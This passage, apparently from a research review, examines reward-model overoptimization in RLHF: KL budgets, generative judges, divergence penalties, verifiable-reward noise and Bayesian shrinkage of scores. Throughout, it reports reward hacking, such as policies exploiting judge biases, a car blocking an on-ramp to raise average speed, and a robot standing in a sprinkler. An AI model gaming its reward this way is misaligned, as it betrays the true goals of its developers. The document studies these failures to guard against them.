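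This slow growth follows from a simple argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and provide no information about the rest. If true values are normal with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M outputs exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2M), which is therefore the most any method can gain from the data. A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). Developers should therefore increase the budget in proportion to log M, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

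For the smallest proxy, √log M and log M fit almost equally well, with R² of 0.992 and 0.990, while √M fit worse, with R² of 0.803. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M had a clearer advantage. The experimenters saw the same trend when they reweighted a pool of samples to imitate the KL-penalized optimum, but they did not train any policies.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one. Some answered directly, while others reasoned first. During training, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, the reward model chose between them, and DPO updated the policy on the result. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the policies.

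The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the direct judges did, but the policies trained with direct judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 rating points against 60. The reasoning itself may not be the cause of these differences, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently. In a separate test, a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy was better than one trained with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3% accuracy.

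Weaker DPO penalties generally gave higher gold ratings, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. But even with the weakest penalty, the policy moved only about 0.9 nats from its starting point, so these runs may have ended before gold ratings began to fall.

The gold ratings may contain errors that training exploited. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated policy's stories opened with the same line. When a different, larger judge compared the best policy trained with a direct judge to the best trained with a reasoning judge, it preferred the direct-judge policy in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In any experiment with a gold model, a policy can come to fit the gold model's biases as well as the proxy's, and the gold score then overstates the real improvement.

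### Errors that do no harm in training

The size of a scoring error says little about its effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, in a simplified model. Each output has a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. If outputs share no features, the logit of output y changes at the rate

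π(y)·(U(y) − E_π[U]).

The push on an output depends on both its score and its current probability, π(y). An output that scores below the current average becomes less likely, so it usually doesn't matter whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. A wrong score for a very unlikely output also has almost no effect at first, because the push is multiplied by π(y).

Some errors even speed up learning. The table combines true values from one of Shang and colleagues' experiments with invented starting probabilities. The last two columns give the initial push on each logit.

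| Output | Starting probability | True value | Push with correct scores | Push if the mediocre output scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.8 | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 0.79 | −1 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With correct scores, the mediocre output's logit rises about 18 times as fast as the excellent output's. If the excellent output starts out rare enough, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre output and stalls there, because the gradient almost vanishes once one output dominates. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Scoring the mediocre output too low prevents the stall. In the same way, giving a bad but common output a middling score can stall training even though the excellent output still scores highest.

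The helpful error here is an underestimate, while the optimizer's curse comes from overestimates. The result about rare outputs does bear on the curse. The KL-penalized optimum can give a large share of probability to a one-in-a-million output with an inflated score, but a training run of limited length may never reach that optimum. Shang and colleagues prove that if the misjudged outputs start out rare enough, the policy stays close to the one that correct scores would have produced, even with exact gradients. How rare they must be depends exponentially on the length of training, so longer runs quickly weaken the guarantee.

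Best-of-n lacks this protection because it can select a rare output that was sampled only once. The argument also doesn't cover rare outputs that resemble common ones. When outputs share features, changing the probability of one also changes the probability of the others, and training can reach an extreme output through a series of milder versions, as it did with the policy that learned to repeat "the".

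Even a completely accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores under the initial policy. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives the likely ones nearly equal scores provides almost no gradient. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with more variable scores could train a better policy than the true reward.

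These results help explain why accuracy predicts the outcome of training so poorly. Shang and colleagues tried a modified accuracy measure that ignores a misranking when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, and this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

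Rewards from automatic checkers raise the same issues. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding the model only when it satisfied both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both ways of rewarding the model tended to work.

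Other errors do clear damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) distinguishes false positives, where a wrong solution earns the reward, from false negatives, where a right one doesn't. If a checker makes these errors at random with rates p and q, a right solution earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns p. Right solutions keep their advantage as long as p + q is below one, but learning slows as the gap shrinks. Errors that recur on the same solutions do not average out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on clean data gave better results on all three benchmarks than training on data with 50% label noise. Five newer training algorithms did no better on the noisy data than GRPO, the standard algorithm. On competition mathematics problems, the models trained on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the model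 trained on clean data kept improving.

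## What have direct comparisons of divergences found?

In training, a divergence can either penalize moving away from the reference policy, as in the previous sections, or measure how far the policy is from a fixed target distribution. Changing the penalty changes the ideal policy. With a fixed target, the ideal policy is the target itself whichever divergence is used, so the choice affects the result only if the model cannot match the target or training stops before it does.

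The ordinary KL penalty fits both descriptions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the identity

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·[log Z − KL(π‖p)],

where p is the KL-penalized optimum, proportional to π_ref·exp(U/β), and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. Since Z does not depend on π, maximizing the penalized score over any set of policies is the same as minimizing KL(π‖p) over that set. A chi-squared penalty would give a different target. Keeping p and minimizing KL(p‖π) instead would not, because both distances are zero only when π equals p.

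The target p already contains the reward model's errors. In the first example with four answers, the target at β = 1 gives the overrated essay about Zuma 43% of the probability. A model that can match the target will also give that essay 43%, whichever distance its developers minimize.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the policy cannot match the target. KL(π‖p) is an average over the policy's outputs, so it penalizes outputs that the target almost never produces but hardly penalizes leaving out part of the target. Minimizing it tends to concentrate the policy on one peak, or mode, of the target, so researchers call it mode-seeking. KL(p‖π) is an average over the target's outputs, so it penalizes every omission. Minimizing it is mass-covering, and the policy may produce some poor outputs to cover all the good ones.

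Dymetman gives an example with five answers. Three are right and score 1, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two are wrong and score 0, with reference probabilities of 0.25 each. At β = 0.05, the target gives the right answers probabilities of about 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the wrong answers almost none. The table compares two imperfect policies with this target.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three right answers | Chance of a right answer | KL(π‖p) | KL(p‖π) |
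|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 93% | 1.15 | 0.07 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 98% | 0.93 | 0.91 |

If a model could represent only these two policies, minimizing KL(π‖p) would select the concentrated one and minimizing KL(p‖π) would select the varied one. The concentrated policy scores higher on the KL-penalized objective when β is below about 0.064, because its five extra points of accuracy then outweigh its larger penalty.

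Neither a mode-seeking nor a mass-covering fit corrects a scoring mistake. If the target has a large peak at an overrated answer, a mode-seeking fit may settle on that peak or miss it entirely, while a mass-covering fit will give it about as much probability as the target does.

Dymetman's analysis covers rewards with two values, where all right answers tie for the top score. As β shrinks, the target approaches the reference policy restricted to right answers, so it keeps their variety. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so its target narrows towards a single answer, and covering that target faithfully would not preserve variety.

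### Chi-squared against KL with a learned reward model

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties using proxies that look reasonable before optimization. They call U a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with true value V over the reference policy's behavior. This excludes obviously bad proxies such as U = −V, but it allows errors of any size on behavior that is rare under the reference policy. The four-answer example qualifies with r = 0.4, although its top-scored answer is worthless. A learned reward model qualifies if its mean squared error is small, because r is at least 1 − ε when that error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of V.

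In their language model test, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on AlpacaFarm, a public preference dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true value. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy using PPO, and tried nine coefficients for each divergence with five random seeds per setting. Training without a penalty reduced the true value from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16. The table gives the median true value at each coefficient, with the standard deviation across seeds.

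| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

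The best medians, 16.94 and 16.81, differ by less than the spread of the KL runs. But chi-squared was easier to tune. It beat the reference policy at five neighboring coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two, about a factor of three apart. Chi-squared also gained more in settings where seeds agreed closely. Its best coefficient improved on the reference policy by 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The KL setting with a similar standard deviation, 0.08, improved on it by only 0.15.

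Laidlaw and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers from the trained and reference policies, with the best coefficient for each divergence. The median win rate for chi-squared was 52.83%, with a range of 51.98% to 53.98%. The median for KL was 51.50%. The best KL run nearly matched the best chi-squared run, at 53.75%, but one of the five KL runs failed badly, with a win rate of 11.93%.

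One failure in five KL runs, against none in five chi-squared runs, is weak evidence that KL fails more often. If chi-squared runs also failed 20% of the time, all five would still succeed in about a third of experiments. The wide range of safe coefficients is better evidence for chi-squared than the win rates are.

The failed run also casts doubt on the measure of true value. With a standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs, none can have scored more than about 0.7 below the median of 16.81. The large reward model must therefore have rated the failed run at 16.1 or higher, close to the reference policy, although GPT-4o-mini preferred that run's answers only 12% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit the large reward model under enough optimization pressure, so they did not train a policy on it directly. They also used this model's scores to choose the coefficients.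 Picking the best of nine noisy medians tends to overstate the chosen coefficient's performance (the optimizer's curse), probably more for KL, whose results varied more between seeds.

### Which KL did the test use?

The KL penalty in this test may have acted as a forward KL penalty. With z again standing for the density ratio, Laidlaw and colleagues added

log z + 1/z − 1

to the training loss for each sampled answer. Under π the average of 1/z is one, so the average of this term is KL(π‖π_ref), as intended. Training follows the gradient of the loss, though, and the gradient of this term at a sampled answer is (1 − 1/z)·∇log π. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives the same expression for a single token. Averaged over the policy's answers, the first part vanishes because probabilities always sum to one. What remains is

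−Σ π_ref(y)·∇log π(y),

which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL penalty.

The same calculation for their chi-squared term, z + 1/z − 2, gives the gradient of the chi-squared penalty plus that of forward KL. If the training code differentiates both terms directly, the test compared forward KL with a mixture of forward KL and chi-squared. The results would then fit the earlier finding that forward KL does little to limit rare, overrated outputs, but they would be much weaker evidence about the ordinary KL penalty. The correspondence is only approximate because PPO reuses samples from a slightly older policy.

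The original version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, also puts a KL penalty in the loss, and implementations commonly use the same penalty. If a study calls its baseline "reverse KL" without explaining how the penalty entered the gradient, the baseline may have been trained with something else.

### Traffic, insulin and lockdowns

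Laidlaw and colleagues ran four further tests outside language modeling, where a policy takes many actions in sequence. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true reward was a short average commute. Without a penalty, a controlled car learned to stop permanently on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but blocked the cars behind it. Of the other three proxies, one left out the political cost of lockdowns, one weighted the cost of insulin above a diabetic patient's health, and one rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant appeared watered.

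For sequences of actions, developers must also choose whether the divergence compares the actions two policies choose in a given situation or their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the insulin test, a policy could stay close to the reference policy's doses at every step and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds at the best coefficient.

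| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |

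Occupancy penalties did better than action penalties in all eight comparisons, and the margin was wide in the insulin test. KL did slightly better than chi-squared in three of the four environments when the penalty applied to actions, but chi-squared did better in all four when it applied to occupancy. Another variant compared only the situations each policy reached, not the actions it took. With that variant, each divergence did better in two environments, and KL gave the best pandemic result of any penalty, −10.24.

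The occupancy results are the paper's better evidence on how chi-squared compares with KL. Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted the occupancy penalties from the reward instead of differentiating them in the loss, so the problem with the KL gradient does not arise. They also tried about twice as many coefficients for KL as for chi-squared in three of the four environments, which should have favored KL.

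The penalties in this comparison still differed in more than the choice of divergence. The chi-squared penalty was applied as a square root, λ√χ², as in the paper's guarantee, so its effective strength falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy, while the KL penalty's stays constant. The chi-squared estimates were also unstable because they involve exponentials of a classifier's output. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clipped the penalty and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. Clipping weakens the chi-squared penalty on behavior that the reference policy almost never shows, which is where the penalty is supposed to be severe.

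In ordinary language model training, there is no distinction between actions and occupancy, because each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. The distinction matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the environment's response affects what the model sees next.

### Chi-squared preference optimization against DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues isolate the effect of the divergence in their theoretical example with one safe answer and two rare ones. In this example, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) and DPO fit the same reward model to the same comparisons and differ only in how they turn its scores into probabilities, so any difference in true value must come from the divergence penalty.

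Language model experiments cannot hold the fitted reward model fixed in this way. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task. Both methods train the policy and its implied scores together, so changing the formula also changes the scores the network learns. A difference in summary quality therefore reflects both the penalty and the learned scores.

Using the same β for both methods would not make such a test fair either. Near the reference policy, where z is close to one, a small change in log z changes χPO's implied score, β·(z + log z), twice as much as DPO's, β·log z. There, χPO regularizes about as strongly as DPO with twice the β. An advantage for χPO at equal β could therefore come from this stronger regularization alone, and not from the particular shape of the chi-squared penalty.

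### Rewards that a program can check

Most of the recent comparisons use verifiable rewards and usually report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Training with such rewards often raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers Pass@k for large k, sometimes below the starting model's.

*The Choice of Divergence* attributes this partly to the mode-seeking KL penalty and replaces it with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write database queries from the BIRD dataset and was evaluated on BIRD and a second dataset, Spider. The results for each training method are percentages. A greedy answer is the one the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token.

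| Training | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, Pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| GRPO with KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Both alternatives beat plain GRPO on every measure. Forward KL and ordinary KL are practically tied on BIRD, but forward KL better preserves the model's performance on other data. The difference is clearest on mathematics problems, which this training did not cover. The starting model averaged 60.4% on them, compared with 61.0% after training with forward KL and 48.5% after training with ordinary KL.

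The experiment changed which questions were penalized, as well as the divergence. Before training, the experimenters sampled eight answers to each question from the starting model. Questions with at least six right answers went into a rehearsal set, where the new divergences applied without the reward, while the remaining questions had a reward and no penalty. In the KL baseline, the penalty and the reward applied to the same questions.

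The results depend heavily on how the questions are divided between rehearsal and reward. A variant that used every question for both raised the Jensen–Shannon model's Pass@16 on BIRD from 72.4% to 76.6% but lowered its greedy accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, below that of plain GRPO. The 4.2-point change in Pass@16 is seven times the gap between KL and Jensen–Shannon in the table.

A cleaner comparison uses three divergences intermediate between KL and forward KL. Moving towards forward KL raised Pass@16 on Spider from 80.1% to 82.5% and then 83.6%, and on BIRD from 69.1% to 69.8% and then 70.4%. Greedy accuracy hardly changed. The gains are small, but all are in the direction the mass-covering account predicts. The main table is based on three training runs per method. The experimenters also tried several KL coefficients and chose 0.01, because with coefficients above 0.02 the model learned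 no better than an unpenalized baseline.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports the opposite result on mathematics. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ordinary KL gave a higher Pass@16 than forward KL on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%). Forward KL did better on AIME25 (18.9% against 11.8%). The suggested explanation is that forward KL keeps the model's choices more random than mathematics requires.

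The two studies used "forward KL" for different things. In *The Choice of Divergence*, the model keeps training on whole answers that the starting model wrote. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the penalty compares next-token probabilities along answers that the current model writes. If the current model has stopped using some line of reasoning, the penalty never applies to the later steps of that reasoning. The second version therefore covers much less of what the starting model could do, which may explain part of the disagreement.

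The ranking in the 2026 study is also uncertain because implementation details had large effects. Subtracting an average value from the penalty, a change intended only to improve the training signal, lowered the MATH500 result for ordinary KL from 84.8% to 68.3%. This drop was larger than the effect of switching the direction of the divergence, and it put ordinary KL behind forward KL on this benchmark. The reported standard deviations come from resampling answers, so they do not measure how much a second training run would differ.

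Results also depended on where the KL penalty entered the algorithm. With a 30-billion-parameter model, Pass@16 on AIME24 was 51% with the penalty in the loss and 64% with a correction that penalizes each token for the divergence it leads to later. Training collapsed when the experimenters subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO normalized the reward.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second role of a divergence, the distance to a target. For each group of sampled answers, the method defines target probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward, then adds a loss that pulls the policy's relative preferences towards them. On hard optimization problems such as route planning, it scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version of the problems with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%.

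Li and colleagues present the method as an approximation to mass-covering KL, but its loss is squared error, which stays the same if the policy and the target are swapped. The gain supports matching a target within each group but does not show that one direction of KL is better than the other.

### Why these tests say little about a wrong reward

When a program grades answers correctly, the proxy score equals the true value for the purposes of the test. The error X is then zero for every answer, so there is no overstatement for a penalty to reduce, and a difference between two penalties cannot come from exploiting scoring errors. A method that retains right answers well could still be poor at avoiding overrated ones, as forward KL was in the earlier example with three outputs.

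An answer checked as right or wrong has one of two scores. The density ratio at the optimum depends only on the score, so all right answers to a question share the same ratio and keep their relative probabilities under KL, chi-squared, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. If a model loses most of its ways of solving a problem, the cause must be limited sampling, a model that cannot match the optimum, or training that ends at a different solution. These studies therefore test how penalties affect training in practice, whereas the theory of overrated outputs concerns how the optimum weights different scores.

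Pass@k is also a narrower measure of diversity than its use suggests. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, its Pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^k, regardless of how varied its solutions are. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but the first model has a Pass@8 of 99.6% and the second has a Pass@8 of 50%. A higher Pass@k at the same Pass@1 therefore shows that a model's chances of success are spread more evenly over problems, not that it knows more solutions to any one of them. *The Choice of Divergence* measures variety more directly in a side experiment, starting from a model that wrote queries in five styles. The model gave most of its answers in one style after training with the KL penalty, but kept much more of the mixture after training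 with forward KL.

The rehearsal method could itself preserve a learned reward model's mistakes. *The Choice of Divergence* keeps only answers that the checker marks as right, then uses a forward KL loss to train the model to keep producing them. If a reward model replaced the checker, any overrated answers that the starting model already gave would enter the rehearsal set, and the loss would train the model to keep producing those too.

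## Can Bayesian shrinkage of the scores remove the effect?

A divergence penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not correct the reward model's scores. Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates before choosing, by combining each one with a prior, a probability distribution over true values before any estimates are seen. If the prior and the assumed errors are right, the true values of the chosen outputs will not fall short of their corrected scores on average, whichever divergence the developer uses. Both are difficult to get right for the outputs that optimization favors.

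### The posterior mean

Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean v₀ and variance τ², and that the reward model adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance s². After seeing a score u, we weight each possible true value v by its prior density times the density of the error u − v:

exp(−(v − v₀)²/(2τ²) − (u − v)²/(2s²)).

The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is another normal distribution, called the posterior. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives its peak, which is also its mean:

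V̂ = v₀ + h(u − v₀), where h = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The ratio h is again the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences in value. The posterior variance is h·s². If v₀ = 0 and both variances are one, a score of 2 shrinks to 1.

For other distributions, the posterior mean E[V | data] need not be linear in the score. If the developer knows only an output's score, the posterior mean is the height of the regression curve at that score.

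### Why the disappointment disappears

Let D stand for everything the developer uses to choose a policy, including all the scores. The policy π may depend on D in any way. Given D, the corrected scores predict an average value of Σ π(y)·V̂(y), and the expected true value is

Σ π(y)·E[V(y) | D].

The two sums are equal because V̂(y) is by definition E[V(y) | D]. This doesn't depend on the rule that produced π, so it holds for best-of-n and every f-divergence penalty, at any strength. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from a group at the research program AI Safety Camp, proves the case of choosing a single action.

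If three options have true values and errors that are all independent standard normal variables, the highest raw score averages 1.20. The option with that score is worth 0.60 on average, which matches its average posterior mean. Someone who knew the true values would average 0.85. The errors still cause an average regret of 0.25, but no other rule based on these scores would do better.

The guarantee holds on average over true values drawn from the prior. If all three options are worth zero, the highest posterior mean still averages 0.42, so the decision-maker is disappointed. In other cases, the options differ a lot and the chosen one is worth more than its posterior mean, which offsets the disappointment.

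The posterior also has to use all the data that influenced the choice. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that a Bayesian needs no adjustment for selection, because the posterior already takes account of the data. In *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, Lu and Deng (2016) show the error from using only the winner's score. In one of their examples, the true values of ten treatments each have a variance of 1, half of which comes from a component that all ten share. The scores have independent errors with a variance of 4. If the highest score is 3.25, shrinking that score alone gives an estimate of 0.65, but the expected true value of a winner with that score is only 0.40.

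Conditioning on all ten scores removes the discrepancy. The posterior mean gives the winner's score a weight of 0.158 and each of the other nine a weight of 0.047, because low scores among the other nine are evidence that the shared component is low. If the treatments instead share more of their error than of their true value, Lu and Deng find that shrinking the winner's score without using the others gives an estimate that is too low instead of too high.

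### Equal noise leaves the ranking alone

If every output to a prompt has the same prior and the same error variance, then V̂ rises with the score. Best-of-n therefore picks the same output as it would without shrinkage, but the estimate of that output's value is more accurate.

Under a KL penalty, shrinkage multiplies every score difference by h, so the optimal policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(h·U(y)/β).

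Shrinkage that multiplies all score differences by h gives the same optimum as the raw scores with β/h in place of β. This holds for every f-divergence, because the optimal density ratio depends only on score differences divided by β. With h = ½, shrinking the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty strength.

A larger β helps only if the original β reflected a real trade-off between value and KL divergence. In the earlier worked example with unit variances, a policy trained on raw scores with β = 0.74 gains 1.35 in true value and moves 1.84 nats. If each nat really takes away 0.74 units of value, the loss cancels the gain exactly. Training on posterior means with the same β gains 0.68 and moves 0.46 nats, for a net gain of 0.34. But many developers adjust β to reach a target KL distance, and then raw scores and posterior means produce the same policy.

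This shrinkage is uniform only within a single prompt. If the reward model is noisier on some prompts than on others, shrinkage amounts to using a different β for each prompt, which no single β for the whole training run can reproduce.

### Unequal noise can reverse it

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. One output scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, so h = 0.8 and its posterior mean is 1.6. Another scores 3 with an error variance of 4, so h = 0.2 and its posterior mean is only 0.6, which reverses the ranking. If both outputs are equally likely under π_ref, optimizing the raw scores with a KL penalty of β = 1 makes the noisy output 2.7 times as likely as the reliable one. Optimizing the posterior means instead reverses that ratio. Changing β can't reverse the ranking, because every β favors the output with the higher score.

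The same correction helps with the ten boxes of coins described earlier, where nine inferior boxes had noisy labels. With a prior mean of 45 coins and a standard deviation of 5, the estimate for the box labeled 60 shrinks to about 49. The box that reliably holds 50 coins then has the highest estimate.

Both results depend on the prior. In the example with two outputs, the noisy one ranks first again if the prior mean is above 1.67, or if the prior mean is 0 and the prior standard deviation exceeds 2.7. A mistake in the prior mean shifts all the posterior means equally when the noise is equal, so it cannot affect the choice. With unequal noise, it shifts the posterior means of the noisier outputs more.

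### Expected value, optimism and pessimism

After shrinkage, a developer could also reward or punish the uncertainty that remains. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives an argument for each from similar mathematics. Let μ and σ² be the posterior mean and variance of an output's true value.

A developer who has the correct posterior and wants the highest average true value can use μ alone, and gains nothing by adjusting for σ². For any fixed policy, the objective E_π[V] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) is linear in the true values, so its average over the posterior depends only on their means.

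The optimistic answer comes from control as inference, an approach that treats choosing a policy as a problem of conditional probability. It assumes that an output with reward r "succeeds" with probability exp(r/β), on a scale where the highest possible reward is zero, and then asks which outputs are likely, given success. Averaging over the uncertainty in r replaces the reward with

β·log E[exp(r/β)],

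which is μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal posterior. (A normal distribution has no highest value, so exp(r/β) is not literally a probability in that case.)

The bonus for uncertainty comes from the assumption about success. Suppose β = 1 and two outputs are equally likely under π_ref. One is certainly worth −2, and the other is worth 0 or −4 with equal probability. Their expected values are equal, but the uncertain one succeeds with probability 0.51 and the certain one with probability 0.14. The resulting policy therefore makes the uncertain output almost four times as likely as the certain one, although someone who cares about average true value has no reason to prefer it.

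The pessimistic answer allows for a wrong posterior. An imagined adversary picks a worse distribution for each output's reward, at a cost of β times its KL divergence from the posterior. The worst case is

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

or μ − σ²/(2β) for a normal posterior. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's own KL penalty, but they note that the two express different things and need not match.

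The table applies the three treatments to the outputs from the ranking example.

| Treatment | Reliable output (score 2) | Noisy output (score 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, μ | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Pessimistic, β = 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.25 | 1.2 | −1.0 |

Shrinkage reduces the noisy output's score from 3 to 0.6, so it no longer ranks first. At β = 0.25, the optimistic bonus puts it first again. The pessimistic penalty keeps the corrected ranking but discounts the noisy output a second time.

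If the posterior is correct, the second discount lowers expected true value. Suppose one output is certain to have a true value of 1 and another has μ = 1.2 and σ² = 0.8. At β = 1 the second output's pessimistic score is 0.8, so the developer picks the first and loses 0.2 on average. Pessimism makes sense for a developer who doubts the posterior, and the chi-squared guarantees described earlier use no prior. A developer who especially wants to avoid bad outcomes can include that preference in the definition of true value and maximize its expectation.

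The formula for a normal posterior can discount too much when the posterior is not normal. If an output has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth 0, the formula gives −0.8 at β = 0.05, which is below the lowest possible value. The exact pessimistic score is 0.08.

All three treatments need a posterior, but an ordinary reward model produces only a score. Developers can train several reward models and use their disagreement to estimate σ², as in the experiments in the next section, but the estimate is rough. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the variance itself. Standard training data also discard information about confidence, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference become the same label.

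### Where does the prior come from?

Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects on Coverage Critic that people often have no basis for the prior. Smith accepts that the Bayesian method may be excellent for an organization with many past estimates of activities and precise measurements of how those activities turned out, but calls it "unworkable" for most charitable decisions that involve the optimizer's curse because such data do not exist.

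Smith calls this kind of mistake a "wrong-way reduction". Meaningness' *Wrong-way reductions* explains that the term means replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder, or even impossible. Estimating a charity's value is hard, but estimating the distribution of all charities' values and of one's own errors may be harder.

One reply is that using raw scores also assumes a prior. As the prior variance τ² grows without limit, h approaches one and the posterior mean approaches the raw score, so raw scores are right only if true values vary far more than errors do. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) attributes a similar view to Dawid, who blamed odd results under selection on poor priors rather than on Bayesian updating. This reply shows that some shrinkage is usually better than none, but not how much to use.

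It is easier to estimate h for reward models than for most charities, because people can judge the true value of a sample of outputs, and regressing true value on score then estimates h directly. But such a sample contains few of the rare outputs that optimization makes more likely, so Smith's objection remains strongest for those.

Analysts can also estimate the prior from the set of options. A hierarchical prior treats v₀ and τ² as unknown and learns them from all the estimates together. If only v₀ is unknown and all the errors have equal variance, each score shrinks towards the average score Ū:

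V̂ = Ū + h(U − Ū).

This suits reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler's paper and his own with Rogard and Lu both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Gelman, Rogard and Lu also tried the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to measure how much selection inflates the winners' estimated values.

Estimating τ² is harder, because the variance of the scores gives only the sum τ² + s². If the scores have a variance of 5 and the developer believes the errors have a variance of 4, the developer will estimate that τ² = 1 and h = 0.2. If the error variance is really 4.5, the correct h is 0.1, so the corrected scores still exaggerate differences in value by a factor of two.

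### Shrinkage in online experiments

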